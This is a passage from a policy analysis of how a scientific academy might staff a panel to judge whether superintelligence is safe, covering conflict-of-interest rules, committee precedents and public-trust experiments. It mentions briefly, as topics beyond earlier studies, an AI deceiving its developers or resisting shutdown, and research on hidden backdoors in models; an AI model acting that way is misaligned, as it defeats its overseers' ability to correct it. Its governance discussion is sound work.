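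The academies did not reserve the leading roles for members either. Tom Mitchell, who founded the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, is a member of the National Academy of Engineering and co-chaired the committee on AI and work. His co-chair, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, was an outside expert. Both co-chairs of the life sciences committee were also outside experts.

All three machine learning specialists on the work committee belonged to the National Academy of Engineering, including Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Manuela Veloso, who runs AI research at the bank JPMorgan Chase. None of the four specialists on the life sciences committee belonged to an academy. Academies can supply eminent people who know AI in general, but they went outside their membership when the question needed people who combined AI with biology or security. A superintelligence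 panel would need a similarly specialised mix, so it would probably look more like the life sciences committee.

Job titles can understate a committee's expertise. The list at the front of the life sciences report gives Heidi Howard's employer as University College Cork. According to the National Academies' longer biography, she is also a bioethicist at Google DeepMind, where she heads the testing of language models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Of the 22 people, she probably had the most direct experience of testing a leading company's models for dangerous abilities. The same biographies show that Alexander Titus had submitted a statement to a Senate forum on AI risk and alignment. Nobody on the two committees had made a career in alignment. On the work study's committee, Horvitz came closest, with research on making AI systems more robust, according to the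 National Academies' biographies.

The life sciences committee filled some gaps in its expertise without adding members. It heard from 15 speakers at its first information-gathering meeting, including John Jumper and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about extreme risks from AI. It also commissioned a background paper on AI models from Brian Hie, a researcher at Stanford and the Arc Institute. Hendrycks gave the committee access to at least one prominent safety researcher, but as a speaker he had no vote on the findings and no right to dissent.

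### Why superintelligence would be harder

All three projects drew on established fields. Seven of the ten people on the work committee were economists, who can compare predictions about AI with decades of employment data. Computer security is a younger field, but defenders can see whether an attack succeeds. The life sciences committee narrowed its question to three harmful applications: designing molecules such as toxins, making an existing pathogen more virulent, and designing a new virus. Biologists know how to test such designs in a laboratory, and according to the report, AI does not remove the need for those tests. A panel judging whether superintelligence is safe would have no such test.

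The projects also studied dangers that come mainly from people, such as a worker losing a job, a criminal using AI to break into a bank, or a terrorist using it to design a toxin. The cybersecurity task covered AI's capacity for deception, but only as a tool for attacks on human victims. None of the projects had to decide whether an AI would deceive its own developers or resist being switched off.

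These reports also had smaller consequences, because governments could accept or ignore them and companies could carry on much as before. A finding that superintelligence was safe could lift a ban, which might be worth billions of dollars to an AI company. Committee members would therefore face more pressure, and critics would examine their careers much more closely than anyone examined those of the economists on the work committee.

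Despite these differences, the life sciences committee is a fairly good precedent for a panel that concludes superintelligence is "not yet shown to be safe". It combined specialists from several fields, drew on people inside companies and published under the academies' name with only one elected member on the committee. It is a much weaker precedent for a verdict of "safe", because none of the three projects had to give a guarantee about a technology that did not exist.

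Time would also be a problem. Wladawski-Berger's article on the report, also titled *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, describes it as a three-year study released in November 2024. Congress had asked for it in a law that took effect in January 2021, almost four years earlier. A committee on superintelligence that took as long could end up judging safety methods that companies had already replaced. A rapid consultation would avoid most of the delay, but it could not issue the formal conclusion that the Statement needs.

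## How conflict-of-interest rules treat company and nonprofit researchers

The National Academies can appoint as many outside experts as they like, but their conflict-of-interest rule excludes many of the people who know most about alignment. Company researchers often own shares in their employer, and a verdict on whether superintelligence is safe could change the value of those shares.

The rule goes back to a lawsuit in which a federal appeals court held, in January 1997, that the law on government advisory committees covered the academies. The academies protested that they would lose their independence, and in December Congress gave them a lighter set of requirements for committees with federal funding. Goozner and Maudlin (2006) recount this history in *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at the National Academies*, a critical review for the Center for Science in the Public Interest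 (CSPI), a US consumer health group. Under the 1997 law the academies must make their "best efforts" to keep people with conflicts off a committee. They can make an exception only if they disclose the conflict and determine that it is unavoidable.

### What counts as a conflict

The current rule is part of the National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021). A candidate has a conflict if the committee's conclusions could "directly and predictably" affect a financial interest of the candidate, the candidate's spouse, partner or dependent child, or an organisation with which the candidate has certain current ties. The table shows how the policy treats a candidate's own ties to a company that the conclusions would affect.

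| Tie to an affected company | If current | If it ended in the last five years |
|---|---|---|
| Employment or business partnership | Conflict | Disclose |
| Paid advice or consulting | Conflict | Disclose |
| Unpaid advice | Disclose | Disclose |
| Post as officer, director or trustee, paid or unpaid | Conflict | Disclose |
| Work as a representative or expert witness, paid or unpaid | Conflict | Disclose |
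| Research funding that has restrictions or was not awarded on merit | Conflict | Disclose |
| Research funding awarded on merit, without restrictions | No conflict | Nothing to disclose |
| Shares, patents or other holdings worth $15,000 or more | Conflict | Nothing to disclose |

The $15,000 floor applies only to holdings, so a $100 consulting fee is a conflict but $14,000 of shares is not. The Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, complained to the National Academies that a person could hold just under $15,000 in each of any number of companies without having a conflict. Diversified funds don't count, even though an ordinary index fund now holds a lot of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

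The academies accept a conflict of interest as unavoidable when they cannot find anyone else who has the specific expertise and experience required, is available to serve, and has no conflict. They must disclose the conflict when they form the committee, post it on their website and record it in the report.

Members must also disclose anything they have published in the past five years that takes a position on an issue central to the study. They must disclose ties in that period to any organisation that has taken such a position, whether or not the organisation has money at stake. These disclosures do not disqualify anyone.

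Much depends on how staff read "directly and predictably". An academy could argue that its report is only advice, and that any effect on a company comes from what Congress does with it. Staff have been lenient before. In 2005 they let Richard Hynes of MIT chair a committee on guidelines for stem cell research while he served on a scientific board at the biotechnology company Genentech. According to Goozner and Maudlin, the staff reasoned that the bioethical questions would have "no differential on industry".

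That argument would be hard to defend if a committee's verdict could end a prohibition, because lawmakers would have asked for the verdict so that they could act on it. The candidates below are for a committee of that kind. For a broader study, the same people might have no conflict, and a company job alone does not rule a person out, since both of the National Academies' 2025 AI committees included company employees.

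### Six candidates

An alignment researcher who works for an AI company and owns its shares has two conflicts of interest, her job and her shares. Either one bars her from serving on a committee unless the academies find the conflict unavoidable. Selling the shares would not be enough, because she would still have the conflict from her job.

A company researcher's opinions don't affect whether the rule excludes her. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which Jacob Coxon left with a public warning about safety. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Someone who says that in public is unlikely to speak only for his employer, but the rule would still exclude him. Under the policy, a finding of conflict "is not an assessment of the individual's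 actual behavior or character".

A former employee's employment conflict ends the day he leaves, and for the next five years he only has to disclose the job. But if he still holds shares worth $15,000 or more, the holdings clause excludes him. He can fix this by selling, though if the company is private he may have to wait for it to organise a sale.

Under this rule, a researcher who left a company and kept $20,000 of its shares is disqualified, but a colleague who left at the same time and sold $5 million of shares last month has no conflict. The list of ties that members must disclose does not include past shareholdings. The distinction is defensible because only the researcher who kept shares would gain or lose from the verdict. POGO objects that people who have taken an industry's money may hope to do so again. The rule also does not cover a researcher who expects to return to a company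 job after the study.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. Employees come to own their shares only after six months, and according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had been there for four. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. On these facts alone, he would seem an ideal recruit and could serve after disclosing his old job.

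But Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* and NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* both report that he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. A verdict on superintelligence would affect OpenAI as much as Anthropic, so the holdings clause excludes him after all if the shares are worth at least $15,000. Neither outlet gives their value, but it would be surprising if they were worth less, since Coxon worked at OpenAI for most of his three years as a researcher.

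The exception would be hard to use for Coxon because he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. A committee could want that experience, but plenty of other people have it, and some of them must have sold their shares. NDTV notes that most researchers who had previously left big AI companies over safety, especially Google, stayed for years and cashed out first. They gave up less than Coxon did and would find it easier to join a committee.

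A nonprofit researcher whose employer campaigns for a ban, such as somebody at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, usually has no conflict of interest under the rules. The employment clause applies only if the employer has a financial interest at stake, and a campaign group doesn't lose money in any direct and predictable way when a committee disagrees with it. The researcher instead falls under the clause on organisations with public positions, which requires only disclosure.

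If the employer paid for the study, a separate clause on independence from sponsors would apply, and the employer's staff could serve only if they met four strict conditions. Some donors to AI safety also own shares in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, for example, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and led an early investment round in Anthropic. A researcher with a grant from an investor like him might have a conflict under the research funding clause, unless the grant was awarded on merit and left the researcher free to publish.

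People in industry would call this lopsided, with some justification. The rule excludes a company engineer with no strong views about superintelligence but admits a campaigner whose job depends on having them. However, salaries and shares are easier to check than beliefs, and staff can balance a member's known opinion by appointing someone who disagrees.

Under the research funding clause, company funding or computing credits can be a conflict of interest for a professor, depending on the terms of the award. Money from an open competition, with no restrictions on the research or on publication, is not a conflict, and the professor does not have to disclose it. If the company can restrict what the professor publishes, the funding is a conflict.

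The policy does not mention computing credits, which are a kind of research support. *Conflicts of interest among committee members* (Krimsky and Schwab, 2017), a critical study of the National Academies' committee on genetically engineered crops, counted in-kind contributions and most research supplies as support. Credits also tend to come with terms of use, which may forbid an alignment researcher from provoking a model into dangerous behaviour. Staff would have to decide whether such terms counted as a restriction on the research. It is unclear whether "research support for the individual" includes money that a company pays to the professor's university, which is how most grants work. POGO asked the National Academies about this in 2021 and received no explanation.

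The rules are simpler for side work. A professor has a conflict if an AI company pays them any fee for advice, or if they sit on its board, even unpaid.

A government institute scientist has no financial conflict, because the employer has no financial interest in the outcome, so eligibility depends on the clause on independence from sponsors. If the employer is paying for the study, the scientist must bring unique expertise or perspective, have no part in related policy decisions, and be legally allowed to serve. The scientist's service must also not compromise the committee's independence or appear to. According to the policy, working scientists in government laboratories often meet these conditions, but senior officials in policy roles do not.

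A scientist at the UK AI Security Institute could probably join a study that the US government had commissioned. A scientist at the small US centre that tests AI models would find it harder, because its staff reportedly have an informal line to the White House. That would make it difficult to argue that his presence did not even appear to compromise the committee. Many government AI researchers have also worked for companies, and those who kept shares would be in the same position as any other former employee with shares.

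### Signatures and open minds

Any of these candidates might have signed a petition, most obviously the Future of Life Institute's Statement, but also *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter on the speed of AI development. Both are public positions, and the pace of development would be an important issue for a committee that had to predict whether companies would build superintelligence safely.

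Members would probably have to disclose having signed a petition to prohibit the technology their committee is studying. The disclosure clause covers statements a member has "authored", alone or with others, which a candidate could read as excluding texts they only signed. But another clause requires members to disclose anything that could significantly affect how the public sees the committee's objectivity, and such a signature clearly could. A signature from October 2025 drops out of the five-year window in October 2030. POGO wants members to disclose all relevant statements, however old.

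A signatory must still pass the open-mindedness test, but very few scientists are, in the policy's words, "not open to any new learning or discussion". Signing the Statement is weak evidence of a closed mind, because it names the conditions for lifting the prohibition, and a signatory could decide they had been met without contradicting it. *Pacing the Frontier* is about speed, and its position is compatible with almost any view of whether a safe method exists. A scientist who wants a permanent ban whatever the evidence would be a harder case, as would one who had publicly called loss of control impossible.

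Coxon would probably pass this test because he seems to be weighing evidence, even though he has written that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its rivals, and Mint reports that he suggested a temporary pause might be necessary.

In practice, protests may affect who serves on a committee more than the test does. In 2004 the academies appointed William Happer, a Princeton professor known for his scepticism about global warming, to chair a study of changes to federal air pollution rules. The committee also included Brian Mannix, who had written that the programme under review deterred investment in refineries and power stations. Both men resigned after protests. A committee on superintelligence would attract campaigns from both sides, and staff might find it easier to drop a controversial nominee than to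 explain why they considered him open-minded.

The academies have also been inconsistent about whether to ask candidates about their views. A panel they convened in 2004 argued that nobody should have to reveal personal positions on particular issues to join a federal advisory committee, but the academies' own forms had been asking candidates for their articles, testimony and speeches since 2003.

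### Where the rule has failed

Outsiders have checked the academies' committees several times and found ties that the academies had not disclosed. The three reviews in the table used different definitions, so their percentages are not comparable.

| Review | What it examined | Members with ties | What the academies had disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goozner and Maudlin, for CSPI | 21 committees, mostly on health and the environment | 56 of 320 | Fewer than half of the ties |
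| Krimsky and Schwab | The 2016 report on genetically engineered crops | 6 of 20 | None |
| POGO | The 2021 report on discarded drugs | 9 of 14 | 2 of the 9 |

The CSPI review counted any financial tie from the past five years to a company or industry with a stake in the study. It also looked for broader leanings, and found 66 people who leaned towards industry and nine with close links to environmental or public interest groups. The reviewers did not choose the 21 committees at random, so their 18% figure is not an estimate for the academies as a whole. Schmidt (2006), in *Research Issues*, reports that Merrill Goozner acknowledged finding no evidence that industry ties had distorted the academies' conclusions, but thought they might have made committees less bold.

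Bill Kearney, the academies' spokesman, replied that CSPI's definition would exclude people with no financial stake in a study and make it nearly impossible to recruit qualified experts. CSPI's own figures suggest he exaggerated, since more than four-fifths of the people it checked would have passed its test.

The crops committee had reported that it "did not identify any conflicts of interest among its members". Krimsky and Schwab searched patents, journal articles and CVs and found that five members had research funding from companies, five had patents or patent applications, and four had both. All six members' interests favoured genetic engineering. The researchers looked back to 2012 and counted interests of any value, but they thought that five of the six would have had conflicts under the academies' own rules too.

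Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Several of the patents belonged to university foundations, and one dated from 2002, so it is debatable how much their inventors stood to gain from the report. Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, a group that campaigns against genetically engineered crops. The National Academies (2017) did not use these arguments in its reply. It called it "unfair and disingenuous" to apply an outside definition in place of its own policy, with which it said every member had complied. It also pointed out that the committee had reviewed about 1,000 publications and posted the funding sources of hundreds of them. The reply did not address any member's patents or grants.

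The discarded drugs study did more damage. Congress had asked whether drug companies should refund the cost of medicine left over in oversized vials. The committee advised the government not to try to recover the money and to stop tracking the waste. POGO's *At Least Half of Panel Advising Congress on Drug Policy* (2021) found that seven of the 14 members had past or current ties to drug companies that the committee's report did not mention. The committee's report disclosed two more members' conflicts as unavoidable, and one of them worked for a drug company at the time.

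One of the seven, the Harvard economist and physician Anupam Jena, was an expert witness for Merck at $875 an hour while he served. Another, Kavita Patel, had sat on the board of a cancer drug company until it was sold in 2019. KHN's *National Academies’ Report Took Pharma-Friendly Stance After Millions in Gifts From Drugmakers*, a health news investigation published before POGO's, put her expected gain from the sale at about $1.4 million. Both told reporters they had disclosed what the academies asked for. Kearney defended the committee's balance and said the academies had found no other current conflicts when the committee convened.

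The rules covered current conflicts of interest, so the timing of a member's paid work mattered. Tina Shih, a member who studies the cost of cancer care, had done paid work for a drug company ten days before the academies first approached her. She told POGO that an ongoing relationship should have disqualified her, but the work was over. The 2021 policy, which replaced the one in force during the study, would have required the academies to disclose the work.

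The new policy would probably have excluded some members. The old policy treated expert testimony as a conflict only if the lawsuit was directly related to the committee's subject, whereas under the new one it depends on whom the witness is working for. Medicare had paid Merck at least $92.7 million for discarded medicine over three years, so Jena's work for the company would seem to be a conflict. POGO asked the National Academies whether the new policy would have barred anyone on that committee and got no answer.

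This is an improvement, but it depends on candidates being truthful about themselves. In 2006 the academies told CSPI that they appointed too many people each year to investigate each one independently, and the completed forms are confidential. KHN reported that a transplant surgeon resigned from another committee in 2021 after *The Washington Post* asked about a possible conflict involving a consulting job.

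Outsiders would have a harder time finding conflicts of interest among AI researchers. POGO relied heavily on a federal database of payments from drug companies to doctors, and no such database exists for AI researchers. Outsiders also generally can't see who owns shares in a private AI company. Coxon's OpenAI shares became public only because he gave an interview.

The rule also doesn't cover the academies' own income. KHN found that drug companies had given the National Academy of Sciences at least $10 million since 2015, and Krimsky and Schwab reported that three leading agricultural biotechnology companies had each given up to $5 million. An academies spokesperson told KHN that companies with a direct financial interest can pay for a consensus study only in rare circumstances. POGO lists Google among the National Academies' corporate donors, so critics could raise the same issue about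 a verdict on superintelligence.

### Strict rules and scarce experts

One response to these failures is a stricter rule, such as POGO's proposal to abolish the $15,000 floor and disqualify anyone with a relevant tie in the previous ten years, with publicly justified exceptions where necessary. That may be sensible for a committee on drug prices, but on superintelligence it would disqualify everyone who has ever worked at Anthropic, which is less than ten years old, and almost everyone who has worked at OpenAI. It would also disqualify professors whose laboratories depend on company money. The academies would then have to grant exceptions to most of the people they wanted.

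The present rule has a milder form of the same problem. The academies can call a conflict unavoidable only after failing to find someone with the same expertise and no conflict. That condition becomes easier to meet as experts gather in a few companies. Each failed search lets in another member with a conflict, and the policy sets no limit on how many such members a committee can have. So the exception is easiest to use in the fields where companies most influence what experts know. The Food and Drug Administration, which has a similar power to waive conflicts, has sometimes held advisory meetings at which most of the members had waivers, according to Goozner and Maudlin.

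How bad this would be for alignment depends on how staff describe the expertise they need. If they want people who understand alignment methods, a decent search should find some without conflicts, since most of the field works outside the frontier AI companies by either headcount. The academies would have little excuse for appointing anyone with a conflict. But staff might ask for people who have tested the safety of unreleased models. Almost everyone with that experience works for a frontier company or did so recently, and many of those who left still own shares.

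A few members with conflicts of interest can have a large influence on a committee. The six on the crops committee were 30% of its members, but Krimsky and Schwab found that they supplied all of its expertise in plant biotechnology, molecular biology, plant breeding, weed science and food science. They may have written entire chapters of its report. Similarly, two company researchers on a committee of 12 could be the only members able to judge whether an alignment method works. The other ten would then have to rely on their judgment or leave the question open.

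Company researchers can influence a committee without sitting on it. Kearney told POGO that the conflict policy does not apply to people who give presentations to a committee. The discarded drugs report drew heavily on a talk by a Harvard professor whose programme received money from drug companies, without mentioning the connection. The National Academies' *Composition and Balance, Conflict of Interest, and Independence* page also lists a separate policy for committees that plan workshops. A company researcher could therefore shape the evidence from outside the committee, and readers could know less about his interests than if he were a member.

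The Royal Society relies more on members declaring their interests. Its policy reports usually include a note that working group members took part as individuals rather than as representatives of an organisation, and declared any potential conflicts of interest. A member who declares an interest can normally stay in the group. A Google DeepMind researcher could join a working group in London without anyone having to show that no independent person was available. That would make it easier to recruit people who know the latest models, but readers would have to judge for themselves how far a member's salary and shares had affected the advice.

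## What outside experts do to an academy's authority

Few readers of a report on superintelligence could follow its technical argument or judge how an author's shares had influenced it, so most would rely on the academy's name. If outside experts had written most of the report, the name might no longer mean what readers thought it did.

### Four sources of authority

A reader can have four different reasons for trusting an academy report:

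- Eminence: the academy elects distinguished scientists, and the report carries their reputation.
- Independence: the authors neither gain nor lose from the answer.
- Procedure: the academy balanced the committee, sent the draft to reviewers and asked the members to reach a consensus.
- Command of the subject: the authors know the field well enough to be right about it.

On most subjects, eminence, expertise and financial independence go together. An academy can staff a report on cell biology with eminent biologists who know the subject and have no money at stake, so nobody needs to ask which of these qualities makes the report credible. On superintelligence, people with all three are harder to find, because most eminent scientists don't know alignment and many of the people who know it best work for AI companies.

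The National Academies explain their credibility mainly by independence and procedure. Guides from around 2005, collected in the National Academies' *NRC Report Development Procedures*, attribute the reports' value to a reputation for "independent, objective, and non-partisan advice" and describe checks at every step of a study. They list Academy membership only among the "other considerations" in choosing a committee. Today's recruitment page, the National Academies' *Contribute Expertise*, mentions that election is among the highest honours in science, but it also promises outside review of every publication. Because the Academies rely on thousands of non-members, they have reason to describe themselves this way, so outsiders' findings are a useful check.

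In *The Brain Bank of America* (1975), the journalist Philip Boffey challenged the academies' independence by examining who paid for their reports and who sat on their committees. Time called the book carefully documented and said the academy liked to think of itself as the supreme court of American science but had often resembled baseball's Hall of Fame.

One of Boffey's examples was a seven-member panel on the food additive MSG. One member had co-founded a laboratory that once tested MSG for a producer, another had done unrelated research for a baby-food company that used it, and two worked for the chemical companies Dow and DuPont. Boffey wanted Congress to pay for academy studies, and he wanted scientists from consumer and public interest groups to balance those from industry.

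*Raiding the Academy*, a hostile review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, replied that Boffey had not found a single academy report that was factually wrong. The reviewer also argued that competent specialists in any applied field will nearly always have industry connections. He overstated the problem, but it is real. *Conflicted Scientists* (McComas et al., 2005) observed more neutrally that the qualities that make scientists attractive to government as advisers often make them attractive to the industries it regulates.

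Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relations between science, law and government, was more interested in what advisers do. Her book *The Fifth Branch*, published in 1990, is about advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not the academies. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, her summary of this work, she says its key insight was that advisers draw the boundary between science and policy as they work, rather than having it fixed in advance, and so help to make policy.

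Her point applies to a verdict that superintelligence is safe, because someone has to decide how small a chance of catastrophe is small enough, and alignment research does not answer that question. Jasanoff (2005), in *Judgment Under Siege*, wrote that governments now want experts to give balanced opinions on issues "that lie within nobody's precise disciplinary competence". She thinks public trust then depends on the knowledge, the experts and the institution through which they give advice. In her view, American debates concentrate on whether the science is good and neglect the institution.

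In *Science on Stage* (2000), the sociologist of science Stephen Hilgartner compares three National Academy of Sciences (NAS) reports on diet and health. One was very influential, critics largely discredited another, and the academy cancelled the third before publication. According to Hilgartner (2000), in *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts*, an article on the book, academy reports usually tell a single story of scientific agreement, and confidentiality hides details that might spoil it. The academy also publishes official descriptions that portray its private meetings as objective and free of vested interests. Hilgartner does not accuse the academy of fraud, since he thinks every advisory body has to control some information.

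The three reports Hilgartner studied came from the same academy, with the same famous members, but were received very differently. So eminence can't have decided whether people believed them. *Toward Healthful Diets* (1980), the one that was discredited, told healthy Americans that they had no general need to eat less cholesterol, and critics soon pointed out that some of its authors had consulted for food companies.

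### What outsiders add to each source, and what they remove

An academy usually loses little eminence by using outside experts. Such experts wrote most of the National Academies' 2025 reports on AI, which still came out under the academies' name. An academy's distinguished members in effect vouch for people the reader has never heard of, which is worth something only if at least one of those members can judge whether the experts are competent.

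Reason's reviewer thought the academy had an informal way of making sure of this. He claimed that every panel Boffey listed included a "watchdog", an eminent academic who belonged to the academy and had no sympathy with industry. The watchdog came from a neighbouring field, so he could follow the arguments without sharing the specialists' assumptions, and he could take a complaint straight to the academy's president. The reviewer inferred this from lists of names, so the pattern may have been a coincidence. But the idea is sensible and needs only one or two people. Shafi Goldwasser, who has proved results about hidden backdoors in AI models, could fill this role on a superintelligence panel.

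An outside expert makes a panel less independent if they work for an AI company and own shares in it, but not if they are a university researcher with unrestricted grants. Election to an academy doesn't make anyone independent. John Jumper is an NAS member and works for Google DeepMind, so including him on a panel would raise the same problem as including his unelected colleagues.

Outsiders go through the same procedure as members, and they can improve it by bringing in views the committee would otherwise miss. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) describes two FDA cases with very different outcomes. In one, the FDA wanted to know whether sulfites, chemicals that stop food from discolouring, were dangerous to people with allergies. A scientific federation appointed a panel, which first recommended warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, the food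 industry and researchers, the panel instead advised a ban on some uses, including on fresh produce at salad bars. The FDA agreed, and nobody seriously objected.

In the other, the FDA set up something closer to a court, with three scientists as judges and others as witnesses, to decide whether the sweetener aspartame was safe. The judges were good at identifying where the experts disagreed, but critics still accused the panel of bias. The judges wanted more tests on whether aspartame caused brain tumours, but the FDA overruled them and approved some uses without waiting. Jasanoff explains the difference by arguing that people who negotiate over evidence tend to converge, whereas people who argue as opponents have reasons to look for flaws in each other's claims. Two cases can't establish that, and aspartame may have been the harder question. But they give an academy some reason to include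 alignment researchers in its deliberations as well as calling them as witnesses.

Outside experts would supply nearly all of an academy's expertise in AI alignment. The academy could do without that expertise only if any good scientist could judge whether superintelligence is safe.

### Do outsiders dilute an academy's authority?

When the NAS publishes a report on earthquakes, the seismologists among its members can read it and object. Very few members could do the same for a report on alignment, so the academy would put its name on a judgment that its members could not check. The draft's reviewers would have to come from the same small field as the authors. The elected overseers would confirm that the authors had answered the reviewers' comments, but could not tell whether the answers were right.

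Critics already complain about committees borrowing an academy's authority, even on subjects that many members understand. An article from the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank, accused two academy committees on biotechnology of apparent bias and compared the academy to a burger chain that gives paying customers what they order.

A report on superintelligence would be easier for critics to attack, because they could say that AI companies wrote it. If company researchers had drafted the chapters on safety methods, that would be partly true.

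The claim about checking would also count against the academy's existing reports, though, because its members don't check those either. They don't vote on them, and most never read them. The academy guarantees that it chose competent people and made them answer their critics, and it can do that for fields in which it has few members. It does need staff and a few advisers who can recognise competence in alignment, but that is a much smaller requirement than a membership that understands the subject.

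The claim that companies wrote the report is harder to answer, but it applies only to authors with a stake in the verdict, and many outside experts have none.

### Do outsiders create it?

Suppose instead that an academy appointed 12 of its own members, all brilliant and none with any money in AI, and they concluded that nobody had shown superintelligence to be safe. The companies would point out that none of the 12 had ever trained or tested a leading model, and that the committee had relied on published papers, which described methods the companies had since replaced. Machine learning researchers who disliked the conclusion would say the same.

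Companies would probably dismiss an unwelcome verdict whoever wrote it, so winning them over is too high a standard. The main audience is undecided lawmakers and scientists, who would want to know whether the committee understood the technology. An alignment researcher's signature would help reassure them.

How much an outside expert's signature added to a report's authority would depend on the verdict. If a committee found that superintelligence was not yet safe, the signature of a researcher at a frontier AI company would make the report much more persuasive, because she would be going against her employer's interests and could answer critics who said the committee didn't understand the technology. If it found that superintelligence was safe, her signature would make readers suspicious. The signature of a prominent campaigner against superintelligence would be more persuasive on a report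 that found it safe, since readers would already expect him to call it dangerous.

A leading company might benefit from a prohibition that stopped its rivals from catching up, so a cautious verdict is not always against its interests. But the Statement would also stop the company from building the product it hopes to sell.

### The 1974 committee on recombinant DNA

The best precedent for an academy relying on active researchers comes from genetics. By 1973 scientists could join pieces of DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. That June, researchers at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the NAS to look into the hazards. The academy's president, Philip Handler, turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, who gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974. Eleven scientists signed the resulting letter, which *Science* published in July as the statement of an academy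 committee.

They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not naturally carry. The other was linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, to set up an advisory committee, and they proposed an international meeting. They admitted that they had little experimental evidence for the risks that worried them.

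Four of the 11 were NAS members: Berg, James Watson, Norton Zinder and David Baltimore, who had joined that spring. The other seven were outside experts, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had led the invention of the technique that had raised the concern. A committee chosen entirely from the academy's 1974 membership would have left both of them out. Nobody on the committee had turned 50, and the academy later elected six of the seven outsiders, starting with David Hogness in 1976 and ending with Boyer in 1985.

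As far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world observed the pause, although nobody could have forced them to. The academy's name helped, and so did the prospect that the NIH would act. But the letter was most unusual because its signers were asking for a pause in their own experiments. Berg had already postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody could say that the signers misunderstood the science or were protecting their careers.

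Some critics thought the committee too narrow because all 11 members were working biologists, with nobody from public health or from outside science. In February 1975, scientists at the international meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared Asilomar to arsonists forming their own fire brigade. A statement in the record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) hearings criticised Baltimore's arguments for studying tumour viruses. The statement included its own writers in the criticism, saying "we can hardly trust ourselves to be altruistic" about their own work, and called for people from other fields on the committees that reviewed that work.

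Other critics thought the committee had been too cautious. Watson came to regret signing the letter, and the technique turned out to be much safer than the signers had feared. The NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years.

Overall, the case supports the view that outside experts give an academy authority. It also fits the idea that how much they contribute depends on the verdict, because specialists were very persuasive when they asked for restraint and much less so when they decided the work could go on.

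The 1974 letter is a limited precedent for two reasons. The NAS then had many biochemists and geneticists who could follow the argument and check the committee's judgment, whereas today's members could not do the same for a judgment about alignment. The scientists who wrote the letter also had less money at stake than AI researchers do now, and were mostly giving up time. Even so, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method four months after the letter appeared, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Today the academies' staff would probably have asked both men about conflicts of interest.

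### Experiments on composition and trust

Nobody seems to have tested whether people trust an academy report less when outsiders wrote it. *Towards a Systematic Understanding of How to Institutionally Design Scientific Advisory Committees*, an overview of research on such committees, found few rigorous studies of what makes them effective. But several experiments have measured how Americans react when industry scientists take part in research or give advice.

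In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (2017), Besley, McCright and colleagues told people about a planned study of the health effects of trans fats. They randomly varied who would carry it out, using all 15 possible combinations of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit. Participants rated how fair the research would be, for instance whether the partners would hide unwelcome findings. A second experiment was about genetically modified grains.

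A 2019 follow-up by Besley's group, *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, tested whether the partners could repair the damage by promising to keep funders at arm's length, appoint an independent advisory board or publish all their data.

*Public perceptions of federal science advisory boards depend on their composition* (Drummond, Gray and colleagues, 2020) is the study closest to the academies' situation. The researchers described the EPA's Science Advisory Board to a nationally representative sample as 80%, 50% or 20% industry scientists, with academics making up the rest. All results in the table are on seven-point scales.

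| Experiment | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Besley and colleagues, trans fats | 526 | Including Kellogg's lowered perceived fairness by 0.92 |
| Besley and colleagues, modified grains | 627 | Including Kellogg's lowered perceived fairness by 0.73 |
| Safeguards, one at a time | 1,263 | Including Kellogg's lowered fairness by 0.96 to 1.27; the best safeguard raised it by 0.42 |
| Safeguards, combined | 1,076 | Including Kellogg's lowered fairness by about 1; two or three safeguards were no better than one |
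| Drummond and colleagues, EPA board | 900 | Trust in unbiased advice was 0.44 higher for the mostly academic board than for the mostly industry one |

A company's presence lowers trust, and a drop of almost one point on a seven-point scale is large for a study in which people read only a few sentences. In the 2017 experiments, people who thought the research less fair were also less willing to act on it or say the government should pay attention to it.

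Balance helps somewhat. In the trans fat experiment, Kellogg's alone scored 3.64 for fairness, and Kellogg's with all three other partners scored 4.56, still below every partnership without the company. In the grains experiment, the full set of partners scored 4.80, about the same as the weakest partnership without Kellogg's, but each version had only about 40 people, so small differences mean little. On the EPA board, an even split raised trust in unbiased advice by 0.28 compared with an industry majority, but that gain was not statistically significant without controls for people's values and backgrounds.

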